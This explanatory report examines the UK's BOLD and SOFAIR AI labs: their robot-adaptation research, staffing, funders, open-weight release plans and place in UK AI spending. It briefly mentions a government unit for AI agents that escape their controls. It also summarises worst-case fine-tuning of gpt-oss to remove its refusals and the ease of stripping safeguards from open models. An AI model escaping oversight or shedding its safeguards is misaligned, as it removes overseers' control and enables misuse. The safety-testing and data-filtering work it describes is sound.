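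The method has two stages. First, a program generates gaits in simulation and sorts them into boxes by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. With five levels for each of six feet, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 boxes. The program keeps only the fastest gait it finds for each box, and it filled about 13,000 of them. Many of these gaits are slower than the best one on an undamaged robot, but they use the legs differently.

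The second stage begins when the real robot slows down:

1. The robot picks a promising gait, using the speeds from the simulation as its first predictions.
2. It tries the gait for a few seconds and measures its speed.
3. It corrects its prediction for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relies on the left front leg fails, the robot lowers its expectations of others that do the same.
4. It repeats this until it has found a gait almost as good as the best it still expects to find.

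Step 3 reduces the data needed, because one bad trial can rule out hundreds of gaits. The robot doesn't need to identify what is broken. It usually found a working gait in under two minutes.

The store came from a simulation, and simulations are never quite accurate. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes how Cully's group has since had a real four-legged robot build its own store of skills, using a method called URSA. The researchers then disabled joints and whole legs and let the robot search its skills with the 2015 method. This approach did better than DayDreamer, in which a robot learns to predict the results of its actions, in every real-world test except those with a failed back right leg. The result is promising but rests on only two runs.

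The simulated tests were less favourable to URSA. It beat DayDreamer and another method, DOMiNiC, when an upper-leg joint failed, but DOMiNiC did better when a whole leg failed. DOMiNiC keeps only skills that perform nearly as well as the best one, so this result weakens the case for a more varied store, which should help most when the damage is worst. A large store may contain too many poor skills for a badly damaged robot to search quickly.

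Outside the laboratory, there is also nobody to return a robot to its starting point after each trial. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) addresses this and reports that its method helps robots with permanent leg damage settle on a better gait. An inspection robot in a tunnel or on the seabed would need to recover without being reset.

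A good test for BOLD would be whether a robot can recover most of its speed within minutes of damage its designers had not planned for, using only its onboard computer. It would have to do this reliably over many runs and on rough ground. Ntumba reports that Cully's team also hopes to contribute to healthcare and engineering, where robots would have to do much more than walk.

The approach may not work for a robot that cooks or helps a patient out of bed. Six numbers are enough to sort the gaits of a six-legged robot, but these robots can move in many more ways. Using 12 numbers with five levels each would create 244 million boxes to fill. Learning which few numbers matter would help, and URSA is a step towards that because the robot discovers its skills without a person listing them first.

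Rapid motor adaptation, a rival approach that other researchers introduced in 2021, needs no store of behaviours. It uses two neural networks that learn in simulation on a huge range of terrains and loads. One controls the legs, and the other estimates the current conditions from the robot's recent movements, so the robot can adjust in a fraction of a second without trial and error. This works well when the simulation has covered similar conditions. A store of behaviours is most useful in conditions the simulation has not covered, so BOLD will need to show that these are common enough to matter.

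## Who works in the labs, who else pays, and what rules apply?

BOLD's leaders have merged five research groups and plan to run them as one lab. SOFAIR is a looser partnership of researchers at four universities, centred on UCL. BOLD has many company supporters, but few have promised anything specific. The announcements about SOFAIR name no companies.

### BOLD's five groups

| Group | Head | University | Main subject |
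|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Jakob Foerster | Oxford | AI agents that learn alongside other agents and people |
| WhiRL | Shimon Whiteson | Oxford | Learning from rewards and from examples |
| DARK | Tim Rocktäschel | UCL | Open-ended learning |
| LASP | Laura Toni | UCL | Machine learning and signal processing |
| AIRL | Antoine Cully | Imperial | Robots that adapt |

According to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*, the merged lab will take on questions too large for a group with a single lead researcher. The five leaders listed at the launch were Foerster, Rocktäschel, Toni, Cully and Ani Calinescu, an Oxford computer scientist. Whiteson was not on that list or in the ELLIS advertisement, although the university had announced in June that Whiteson would join.

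The University of Oxford says BOLD has more than 80 researchers. EPSRC's £4 million a year for research comes to about £50,000 each, which is less than a postdoctoral researcher normally costs, including university overheads. Many of them must therefore have other funding, and much of the lab existed before the award.

The new posts are for up to 12 BOLD Fellows on 12-month contracts. The university wants them to play a leading part in managing the lab and to take responsibility for its scientific direction, which is more authority than most researchers on short contracts have. This is an odd arrangement for a six-year programme. The fellows' salaries range from £65,336 to £84,663, so twelve of them would cost between £784,000 and £1.02 million a year before pensions and payroll taxes, or about a fifth to a quarter of what EPSRC pays for BOLD's research.

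BOLD is recruiting widely. The university's advertisement is for senior researchers with an established record, but the version ELLIS posted also covers people about to finish a doctorate. It specifically targets staff at frontier labs who feel it is "time to aim higher", and is open to academics on sabbatical, whose own universities would normally keep paying them. By early December, BOLD did not appear to have named any fellows.

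The fellows will have full academic freedom, but EPSRC had asked for a lab with a single vision. Samson Donick, an Oxford doctoral student who helped find industry support, suggested to the University of Oxford that BOLD might reconcile the two by testing many early ideas quickly and scaling up the most promising. The university has not said who will choose which ideas to scale up. The choice could be difficult because one large training run can use the computing time of dozens of small projects.

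### How SOFAIR is organised

SOFAIR grew partly out of the Gen AI Hub, which David Barber also directs. Barber told Niven that experience from the hub had greatly improved the bid and that many hub members had joined the lab. This gives SOFAIR a head start, because many of its researchers already know each other, but it also means some of the new money is going to a network EPSRC was already funding.

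SOFAIR has begun recruiting doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers but has not announced how many it has hired. The University of Oxford says the students will work at the UCL AI Centre in London and make extended visits to the partner universities. Keeping the students together should help them learn from one another, as EPSRC had asked. The drawback is that the partner universities, including distant Edinburgh, will host students mainly as visitors.

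### What have companies promised BOLD?

More than 350 people attended BOLD's launch festival, and several companies sent speakers or statements. The university's account of the event is the best public record of the companies' support.

| Organisation | What it does | Reported support | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Designs AI chips | Grants, computing time and engineering help for BOLD's teams | Already given; no amount promised for the future |
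| AMD | Designs AI chips | Computing, under a memorandum of understanding | Exploratory |
| Iconic | Develops AI for entertainment | Postgraduate studentships | Apparently firm; number not given |
| Lendable | Lends to consumers | Postgraduate studentships | Apparently firm; number not given |
| Nscale | Builds AI data centres | Named as a collaborator | No contribution given |
| Era4 | Technology partner | Named as a collaborator | No contribution given |
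| Hudson River Trading | Trades in financial markets | Spoke at the launch as an "ally" | No contribution given |
| XTX Markets | Trades in financial markets | Spoke at the launch as a university donor | No gift to BOLD given |

AMD's position is the least clear. The University of Oxford wrote that AMD "will provide compute resources". In the same article, Thomas Zacharia, an AMD senior vice president, said only that the company "is exploring" the idea. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties hope to do without obliging either to do it. BOLD can't plan experiments around AMD's chips until it has a firmer agreement.

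The studentships are more modest, but they address a funding problem. On a personal website, Foerster warns applicants that funding is "a recurrent pain point" at Oxford, especially for overseas students, and suggests asking an employer for sponsorship. Company money could cover the part of international fees that EPSRC does not pay, and may help explain how BOLD can plan for 18 doctoral students.

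Iain Dunning, head of AI at Hudson River Trading, co-wrote a paper with Foerster about the card game Hanabi, a test of how well AI agents cooperate. He said at the festival that BOLD's research on alternatives to backpropagation was valuable for applying AI to financial markets. His comment suggests BOLD can interest companies in its riskiest work, though he did not announce any funding for it.

### How the labs are supposed to support themselves

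EPSRC expects the labs to have formal partners by the stage gate. In its call, UKRI asked for "substantial match funding" but set no minimum. Partners can contribute cash or help in kind, for example by endowing professorships, topping up academic salaries or giving researchers space in their own facilities. UKRI also asked for progress towards financial sustainability by the end of the award.

The studentships won't be enough to replace BOLD's second research grant. A doctoral student costs about £27,000 a year at UKRI's minimum rates, so ten would be worth about £270,000 a year. Replacing the grant would take about £4.4 million a year, 16 times as much. To survive in its present form after 2032, the lab would need a large donor, several companies willing to pay for long-term research, or another public grant.

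Spin-outs, companies that researchers set up to sell products based on their work, are another possible source of income. UKRI says both labs will support them and calls BOLD a "breeding ground" for them. BOLD will work with Oxford Science Enterprises, which invests in companies from the university, and Oxford University Innovation, which handles the university's patents and licences. Universities often take shares in their spin-outs, but the shares usually don't pay off, and when they do it can take many years.

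Open publication makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A company can give away its software and charge for support or for running it for customers. It can also use an openly published method to build a product that is hard to copy. Researchers who hope to start a company may still have a reason to delay publishing their best ideas, and EPSRC's request for open sourcing "where possible" allows them to do so.

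A successful spin-out can also end up under foreign ownership. According to WhiRL, the American driverless-car company Waymo bought Whiteson's spin-out, Latent Logic, in 2019. Waymo kept the team in Oxford as its first European engineering base, so the skills stayed in the UK. The government has to decide whether a similar sale by BOLD would count as a success.

### The leaders' jobs outside the university

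Foerster's website lists a second job as a research scientist in Meta's FAIR group and describes the split between Meta and Oxford as "50/50". The page is undated and parts of it are old, so the split may have changed when Foerster took charge of BOLD. Foerster contributed to the *Hyperagents* paper in 2026 as a member of FAIR.

Rocktäschel is one of eight founders of Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that wants AI to improve its own code. GV, Google's venture capital arm, says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that it co-led a $650 million investment in the company, more than ten times BOLD's maximum award. Amazon lists AMD's investment arm and NVIDIA among Recursive's other backers. Amazon's cloud business has also signed a multi-year, $410 million deal with Recursive.

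WhiRL's website lists Whiteson as also holding a research post at Waymo's British arm, but the site's biography of him includes nothing later than 2019, so the post may have ended.

Rocktäschel's position raises the most direct conflict of interest, because Recursive and BOLD have similar research interests. GV describes Recursive's system as "open-ended" and says it will run experiments to improve itself. BOLD's name includes open-ended learning, and its members have built systems that rewrite their own code. If a doctoral student had a promising idea in this field, Rocktäschel could have an interest in it as an academic and as a founder. The student would need to know who owned the idea and whether anyone could delay its publication.

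Foerster's case is more familiar, since many AI professors also work for companies. The main questions are how much time the director has for the lab and who owns work that draws on both jobs. EPSRC asked each university to explain how it would protect the time staff had promised to the lab, but the bids are not public. The launch report lists only the leaders' university posts.

Charlotte Deane, executive chair of the funder, EPSRC, is also a professor of statistics at Oxford. Senior academics often hold the top jobs at research councils. Councils usually keep people out of decisions about their own university, though UKRI's announcement did not describe the arrangements for this award.

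There is a good case for allowing these links. Inside knowledge of what companies have tried helps the labs as much as it helped the panel that chose them. Companies also pay far more than universities, so a ban on outside jobs would probably drive some of the best candidates out of academia. Students benefit from contact with engineers who have trained very large models. EPSRC evidently agrees, as its call asks for secondments "in both directions" between the labs and their partners.

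The universities could keep most of these benefits while reducing the risks. They could publish the leaders' outside roles and the share of time each spends on the lab, and let students choose a second supervisor with no stake in a competing company. Leaders could also stay out of decisions about computing time for projects that overlap with their own businesses.

### Can BOLD reduce dependence on companies it relies on?

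The UK government wants the labs to help with "reducing reliance on others", but BOLD's guaranteed computing time is on NVIDIA chips. The lab also hopes industry and government will help it reach the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, far more than its public allocation. If companies supplied most of the extra computing power, they could affect what the lab is able to study by deciding when to offer more.

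In June 2026, US restrictions on two AI models showed why the UK government worries about relying on foreign suppliers. According to the University of Surrey, the US government told Anthropic that it needed licences to offer its two most capable models to foreigners. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers in allied countries had no warning, and the controls lasted until 1 July.

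A British lab that published its own model would offer some protection against this, because nobody can switch off a copy already on a user's computer. Losing access to new chips would have a slower effect. The US could stop a company from selling them to the UK, but the chips already in Bristol would keep working. That would give the government time to respond, whereas users of an online model can lose it overnight.

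Using more than one chip supplier would also help. Much AI software runs best on NVIDIA's chips, so if AMD did provide hardware, BOLD would have a reason to write code that works on both companies' chips. This would bring it closer to SOFAIR's goal of AI that runs on widely available machines. The lab would still depend on American chip designers, and £60 million is far too little to change that.

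The more realistic aim is to depend less on a few companies' *models*. Barber told the University of Edinburgh that SOFAIR would reduce dependence on "the small number of model providers". NVIDIA has less reason than a model developer to oppose that aim, because it can sell chips to anyone who trains or runs AI. A model developer such as Meta could use BOLD's methods, but it could also lose users to cheaper models based on them.

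### Conditions on the money

EPSRC attached conditions to the awards beyond its standard ones. The labs must show a commitment to making their data, code and implementation as open as possible. They must also consider their effect on the environment, appoint at least one paid staff member responsible for equality and diversity, and set up an independent advisory board.

The call requires the board to include people from industry, academia and the ministry. It does not require a place for a charity, a patients' group or a specialist in AI safety, even though the labs want hospitals and public services to use their work. EPSRC also did not say whether a company that funds a lab can sit on its board. Having sponsors on the board would make it less independent than its name suggests.

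Ethics counted for little in the competition. It was one of four criteria ranked "secondary", the lowest of three ranks, and applicants had 500 words for it out of a total of 7,000, not counting their four-page scientific case. They had to describe the ethical issues in their subject and in how they would carry out the work, and explain how they would limit misuse and accidental harm and manage these risks throughout the project. Anyone using personal data also had to cover consent, anonymity and security. Applicants could instead explain why they thought their research raised no ethical issues.

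A short answer was defensible in March, when nobody knew exactly what the labs would build, but it will be less defensible at the stage gate. By then, BOLD should be able to explain how it will protect participants in its co-scientist studies and how it will test robots designed to try unfamiliar movements. Oxford also hosts the Institute for Ethics in AI, so the lab has specialists nearby.

UKRI's Trusted Research and Innovation programme covers security in research collaborations. Under its guiding principle, partnerships should be as open as possible and "as secure as necessary". UKRI may ask a lab to check a foreign partner's background, identify the risks and show how it will control them.

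Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, must first notify the government, which can block the deal or attach conditions. The government can also examine a university's sale or licensing of technology. In 2022, it used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A sale like Latent Logic's could therefore need approval today, although ministers can intervene only on national security grounds, not just to keep a promising company British.

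Neither set of rules offers much protection once a lab has published its work. If BOLD put a training method online, a foreign company could use it without buying anything or asking for a partnership. The labs' main security decision will therefore be what to publish.

### Should the labs publish their weights?

BOLD has promised to release model weights, and SOFAIR has promised open-source models. Publishing weights lets other researchers test a model thoroughly and adapt it to new uses. A hospital can also run the model without sending patients' records to an outside company.

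The main objection to open-weight models is that a developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, makes this point and adds that safeguards are easier to remove from these models. Users can also run them where nobody is watching for misuse. An online service can block a customer who asks for help with a biological weapon, but the publisher of a downloaded model will never see the request. The report also recognises the benefits of open weights, especially for researchers with few resources.

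The harm that releasing a model could do depends on what it adds to the models already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers tested this by trying to make the company's gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible, training it to be better at biology and hacking and to stop refusing harmful requests. It still did worse in both fields than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. That supported releasing gpt-oss, but OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

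Yarin Gal, one of SOFAIR's leads, has worked on a way to make open models safer. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Gal and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data before they trained models with 6.9 billion weights. The models remained poor at the subject even after the researchers trained them on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtering did not seem to harm their other abilities. However, a model that had never learned the dangerous facts could still use them if someone included them in a question.

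This method suits SOFAIR particularly well because it plans to train its own model from scratch and can choose the data, whereas a lab that adapts someone else's model has to accept whatever went into it. Filtering would cost little compared with training. It works best for narrow, specialised knowledge and would be much harder to apply to hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

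For now, the labs' model weights are unlikely to add much risk. The labs' public computing time only lets them train models well below the frontier, and people who want to misuse AI can already download stronger ones. This could change if BOLD reaches its goal of 5,000 chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, BOLD's entire initial allocation would provide less than half of that threshold, while 5,000 chips would pass it in about 58 days.

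The labs' methods may matter more than their models' weights. If BOLD found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, anyone who read the paper could use the method, including people with bad intentions. A model that would once have crossed the EU's compute threshold could then fall below it. But the method would also make AI cheaper for hospitals and small firms, and keeping it secret would largely defeat that purpose of the award. In an extreme case, a short delay to let safety researchers study the method might be a reasonable compromise.

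Neither lab appears to have published a release policy by early December 2026. BOLD's list of planned releases does not mention safety tests or when it would withhold something. A useful policy would name the tests a model must pass, give someone outside the research team the power to stop a release, and cover methods as well as weights. EPSRC could require each lab to have such a policy to pass the stage gate, before either has a model powerful enough to make release decisions difficult.

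## How does the award fit into the UK's other AI spending?

The £60 million for the two labs equals 3.75% of the £1.6 billion that UKRI plans to spend on AI over four years, but the award runs for six years, so its actual share is lower. If both labs pass the stage gate and spend each grant evenly, they will spend about £40 million in those four years, or 2.5% of the total. The £16 million committed so far is 1% of the total.

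### UKRI's AI strategy

UKRI launched its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, according to National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy*. EPSRC opened the competition for the lab 11 days later. AI is UKRI's largest single investment area for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The strategy's £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI does on the government's behalf, and plans for that work could still change. It excludes AI projects that UKRI funds from its other budgets, so UKRI's total AI spending will be higher.

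The increase is part of a wider change at UKRI. Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) reported that AI spending would rise quickly while funding for curiosity-driven research stayed broadly flat.

UKRI divides the strategy into six areas:

1. New AI technology, and the mathematics and computer science behind it
2. The use of AI in other research
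3. Skills
4. Adoption by businesses and public services
5. Responsible and trustworthy AI
6. Data and computing

BOLD and SOFAIR belong mainly in the first. UKRI wants the UK to lead by 2031 in explainable AI, AI agents, systems that keep a human in the loop, "sustainable" models, and edge computing (running software on or near the user's device). SOFAIR's plans fit edge computing well, and BOLD's co-scientist keeps a human in the loop. BOLD's search for alternatives to backpropagation fits less obviously, although a cheaper way to train AI could also use less energy.

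The strategy gives no sum for any of the six areas, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs are getting a large or small part of the money for fundamental research. UKRI promised to publish a delivery plan "shortly", and that promise was still on its website on 3 August, more than five months after the launch.

### Who pays for ideas, people, machines and companies?

| Programme | Public money | What it mainly pays for |
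|---|---|---|
| BOLD and SOFAIR | Up to £60m over six years | Ideas, and people to work on them |
| EPSRC's nine AI hubs | £80m | Ideas |
| Turing AI Fellowships, November 2026 | More than £39m | People |
| Explainable AI call | Up to £10m over two years | Ideas |
| New national AI supercomputer | £750m | Machines |
| Sovereign AI Fund | About £500m, plus £60m added in October 2026 | Companies |

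The explainable AI call is almost the opposite of the competition for the labs. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* offered up to £482,000 per project, so the call's £10 million would cover about 20 projects of the maximum size, while the £60 million for BOLD and SOFAIR would cover 124. UKRI particularly wanted early and mid-career researchers with speculative ideas, and told them it did not expect every project to succeed or produce a working model.

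Small grants let a funder try many more ideas, including ones from people without the backing of a famous university. But a two-year project can't build a large team, and UKRI does not allow applicants to spend this money on doctoral students. The two approaches could work well together if the labs took up the best ideas from the small projects. The subjects overlap, since the call covers explainability and measuring a model's uncertainty, and SOFAIR is interested in both.

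The Turing AI Fellowships fund individual researchers. On 16 November, UKRI announced 20 new fellows, who will receive an average of just under £2 million each. Seventeen come from a scheme that helps experts in other subjects use AI. For example, Neil Cummins, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, will use AI to study more than a million handwritten wills. The other three come from a scheme meant to attract leading AI researchers to the UK, which is closer to what the labs are doing.

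The government plans to spend much more on AI hardware than on the labs. It announced the supercomputer in June as part of a £1.1 billion hardware plan. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £400 million of the £750 million will buy chips, and £150 million of that is an advance commitment to buy novel designs from start-ups and British firms. The computer should start work in 2030 and join Isambard-AI in the AI Research Resource, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. The labs will then be in their fourth or fifth year, so their early experiments will have to run on existing machines.

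The hardware plan also has some money for research and training. Government Technology's *£1.1 billion to back chip firms* lists £120 million for a hardware innovation programme, £45 million for skills, and at least £20 million to expand the Scaling Inference Lab. (Inference means running a trained model.)

The first four programmes in the table come to about £189 million, a quarter of the price of the supercomputer. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers will use the supercomputer too. Still, research into efficiency could be good value compared with spending on this scale. If BOLD or SOFAIR halved the compute needed for a training run, £400 million of chips could do the work of £800 million. But the government can predict roughly what it will get for £400 million of chips, which no one can do for the labs' research.

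In April, the government launched the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British start-ups. EMEA Finance reported in *The UK government bets big on AI* that the fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company. By then it had backed three start-ups and agreed to give six others computing time. Its larger investments are about the size of a lab's initial grant, but the government gets a share of the company in return. At the end of August, the government also opened a £100 million competition for AI start-ups that could help improve public services, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026).

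### The October 2026 package

On 24 October, the chancellor, John Healey, announced another round of AI spending ahead of the Budget. By Budget day on 28 October, the total had passed £700 million, according to City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026).

Most of the UK's other AI spending is for security. The largest item in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) is £165 million for protection against biological threats. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, gets £120 million. The plan also includes £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important computer systems, £60 million for cyber defence, £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. These items total £479 million.

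British technology companies and chip design get much less. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, £60 million for a scheme to buy research and development, and £18 million for a chip design academy, a total of £138 million. Neither City AM nor Ingham lists any new money for BOLD or SOFAIR.

The £165 million includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will try to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will take part in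 research and hopes to offer access to its models.

Credits are a prepaid allowance for using a company's services. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that none of the companies' £200 million is cash. The lab can't use it to pay a biologist or buy a competitor's services. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value, since businesses normally charge more for a service than it costs to provide. Up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million is help from two American companies.

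Stan noted that the lab had no named director, site or start date when the government announced it, and that the government had not said how many years the £100 million would cover.

### Why accept help from companies the UK wants to rely on less?

The government wants access to the best foreign models and more capability at home. In February, an MP asked about the merits of a "Sovereign Frontier Lab". Narayan replied that US companies provide most frontier models and that the government wanted to secure access to the best ones while protecting national interests. He said it would also build British capability "where it matters most", through computing power, companies and talent. His reply is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, Narayan said the UK could not afford to rely "entirely" on technology built overseas.

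Accepting the credits is reasonable for biosecurity, because a team trying to spot a new disease needs the best model it can get now. BOLD and SOFAIR may take years to produce something useful for that work, if they ever do. Turning down the credits would weaken the biosecurity lab without making the UK any more independent.

The risk comes later, once the lab's researchers have built their software around particular models. When the credits run out, the lab will have to pay the normal price or spend time and money on switching. Having two suppliers should help with that, but it offers little protection against US government restrictions. In June, these covered both Anthropic's models and OpenAI's latest ones, which only a small group of approved US organisations could use, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*.

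As a sensible precaution, the biosecurity lab could keep an open-weight model on British computers and regularly check that its most important tools still work with that model. SOFAIR might supply the model one day, but an existing foreign one would do until then.

### What could "sovereign capability" mean?

Ministers have not clearly defined AI sovereignty. In a Commons debate in March, an MP quoted the technology secretary as defining it as making sure the UK has "what it needs to become a global leader in AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That does not specify what the UK needs or how much of it has to be British. The government has also declined to list its sovereign capabilities, citing national security, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

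In practice, the UK could try to control four things:

| Capability | What it protects against | What BOLD and SOFAIR could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A foreign supplier withdrawing access | Open models, probably well below the frontier |
| Chips | A ban on selling new chips to the UK | No chips, but possibly methods that need fewer or simpler ones |
| Data centres | Losing access to computers abroad | Nothing, since the labs are users |
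| Expertise | Having too few people who can build, test and adapt AI | Trained researchers and published methods |

Owning only one of these leaves gaps. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports research finding that the UK hosts a lot of AI infrastructure but does not fully control enough of it. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* points out that the government's spending on compute would not give the UK a good model to run, even if the UK fully controlled the data centres.

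Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting distinguishes "operational" from "strategic" sovereignty in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. A business can get operational sovereignty by using open-weight models, hosting them in the UK, and designing its systems so that it can change supplier. It still lacks strategic sovereignty if foreign companies control the most capable models. BOLD and SOFAIR could realistically help with operational sovereignty, but they would need a very large breakthrough to provide strategic sovereignty.

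The award's most likely contribution is expertise, because people who know how to train a model can make another when the first goes out of date. The two labs must recruit at least 20 doctoral students between them, which is a small number for a country, and some will probably leave for better-paid jobs abroad. But those who stay would be useful to the AI Security Institute, to start-ups and to any future attempt to build a large British model.

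The government has also treated sovereignty as leverage. On this view, the UK doesn't have to own every layer of the technology if it has something other countries need, because they would be reluctant to cut off its access. The labs are poorly suited to providing this leverage because they intend to publish their methods.

### Is the spending too small or too scattered?

MPs have criticised the lack of a plan more than the total spending. Two weeks after the government announced the labs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) found no coherent framework for technology partnerships that set out which partners and technologies mattered most or what the government hoped to achieve. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told Computer Weekly that leverage "may not be sufficient" and that the UK needed a realistic plan for critical areas. The MPs want an "over-arching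 plan" for technology sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

A month earlier, the same Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had examined how the government buys technology for itself. *Rewiring the state* (2026) warned that public services depend on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026), the committee drew on work by Aleksei Turobov at Cambridge, who argues that AI sovereignty requires building capacity at home.

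In its October reply, the government agreed to develop a strategy against dependence on single suppliers, including more use of open standards, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). But it said its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for digital spending.

This matters for BOLD and SOFAIR even though the report was mostly about ordinary government IT. If a hospital's records and software only work with one company's AI, the hospital can't easily switch to a cheaper British model. Open standards could do as much as a larger research grant to help the labs become useful to public services.

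Other critics want the government to spend more and take more risks. *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026) reported a warning that the UK would end up buying AI instead of developing it unless ministers urgently invested in domestic firms. Two days later, *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog* (Koopman, 2026) reported a call for the government to take greater risks on start-ups.

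That advice is hard to combine with demands for a better return, because a funder that takes more risks will have more failures to explain. Woollacott (2026), in *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms*, reported a parliamentary committee's claim that UKRI was failing to give taxpayers value for money. Taking shares in companies would help, because a few big successes could pay for many failures. It would help less with BOLD and SOFAIR, whose most valuable results may be methods that anyone can use for free.

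Ministers reject the charge of underinvestment. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Defence* (2025), Narayan pointed out that the government had accepted all 50 recommendations of its AI Opportunities Action Plan and wanted the UK to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The best reply to the criticism that the spending is scattered is that the programmes are meant to support one another. In Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), Narayan said the fund combines investment with public computing time, research money and help in winning government contracts. A researcher could in principle develop a method at BOLD, start a company, and get money and GPU hours from the fund.

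Each lab could receive about £30 million, more than three times the average for an AI hub, so the award does not spread money too thinly. The stronger criticism is that nobody has explained how the programmes fit together. That became harder to do when the government moved AI strategy and UKRI into different departments. UKRI could start by stating the funding for each of its six areas in the delivery plan.

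## Can small public labs compete with companies that spend far more?

BOLD and SOFAIR could plausibly find a useful method before much richer companies do, but they have very little chance of building models as capable as those companies' best. How much that matters depends on whether the government mainly wants a scientific discovery, a popular open model or national independence.

### How big is the spending gap?

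The award is worth at most £10 million a year for six years, or $81 million in total at an assumed exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion in 92 days, or $227 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI spends the value of the whole award in about eight and a half hours. It would still take less than half a day at any exchange rate below $1.89 to the pound.

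These costs leave out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). But they include running ChatGPT and finding customers, which a university lab doesn't have to do, so research spending is a fairer comparison. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 went to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing power.

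| Company spending | Per day | Time to spend the equivalent of £60m |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all costs except share-based pay, third quarter of 2026 | $227m | 8.6 hours |
| Anthropic, all costs, third quarter of 2026 | $191m | 10.2 hours |
| OpenAI, research payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $29m | 2.8 days |
| OpenAI, share-based pay, third quarter of 2026 | $28m | 2.9 days |

The companies outspend the labs on trying out ideas as well as on building huge models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the other 90% went on experiments.

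### How much compute does a new method need?

The case for the labs is that they can compete by finding a method that other people want to use, without building the largest model. Many such methods have been cheap to develop.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each. About half of the methods would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether limits on compute would slow AI down. He concluded that even strict limits probably wouldn't slow it dramatically, which is good news for university labs.

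The table shows some of his estimates converted to GPU hours, assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, as in the earlier estimates of what the labs could train.

| Method | What it does | Where the researchers worked | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | Edinburgh | 6 |
| Transformer (2017) | Processes text using attention | Mostly Google | 28 |
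| AdamW (2018) | Adjusts weights during training | Freiburg | 12 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size | Edinburgh and Zurich | 95 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention | Stanford and Buffalo | 432 |

Edinburgh, one of SOFAIR's partners, contributed to two of the five. BOLD's first 3 million GPU hours would be enough to run the published FlashAttention experiments almost 7,000 times.

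These figures understate the resources that discovery requires. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each method, so he left out failed attempts and later tests on larger models. He also had no information about methods that companies keep secret. And a list of successes can't show how many ideas tested with similar resources failed.

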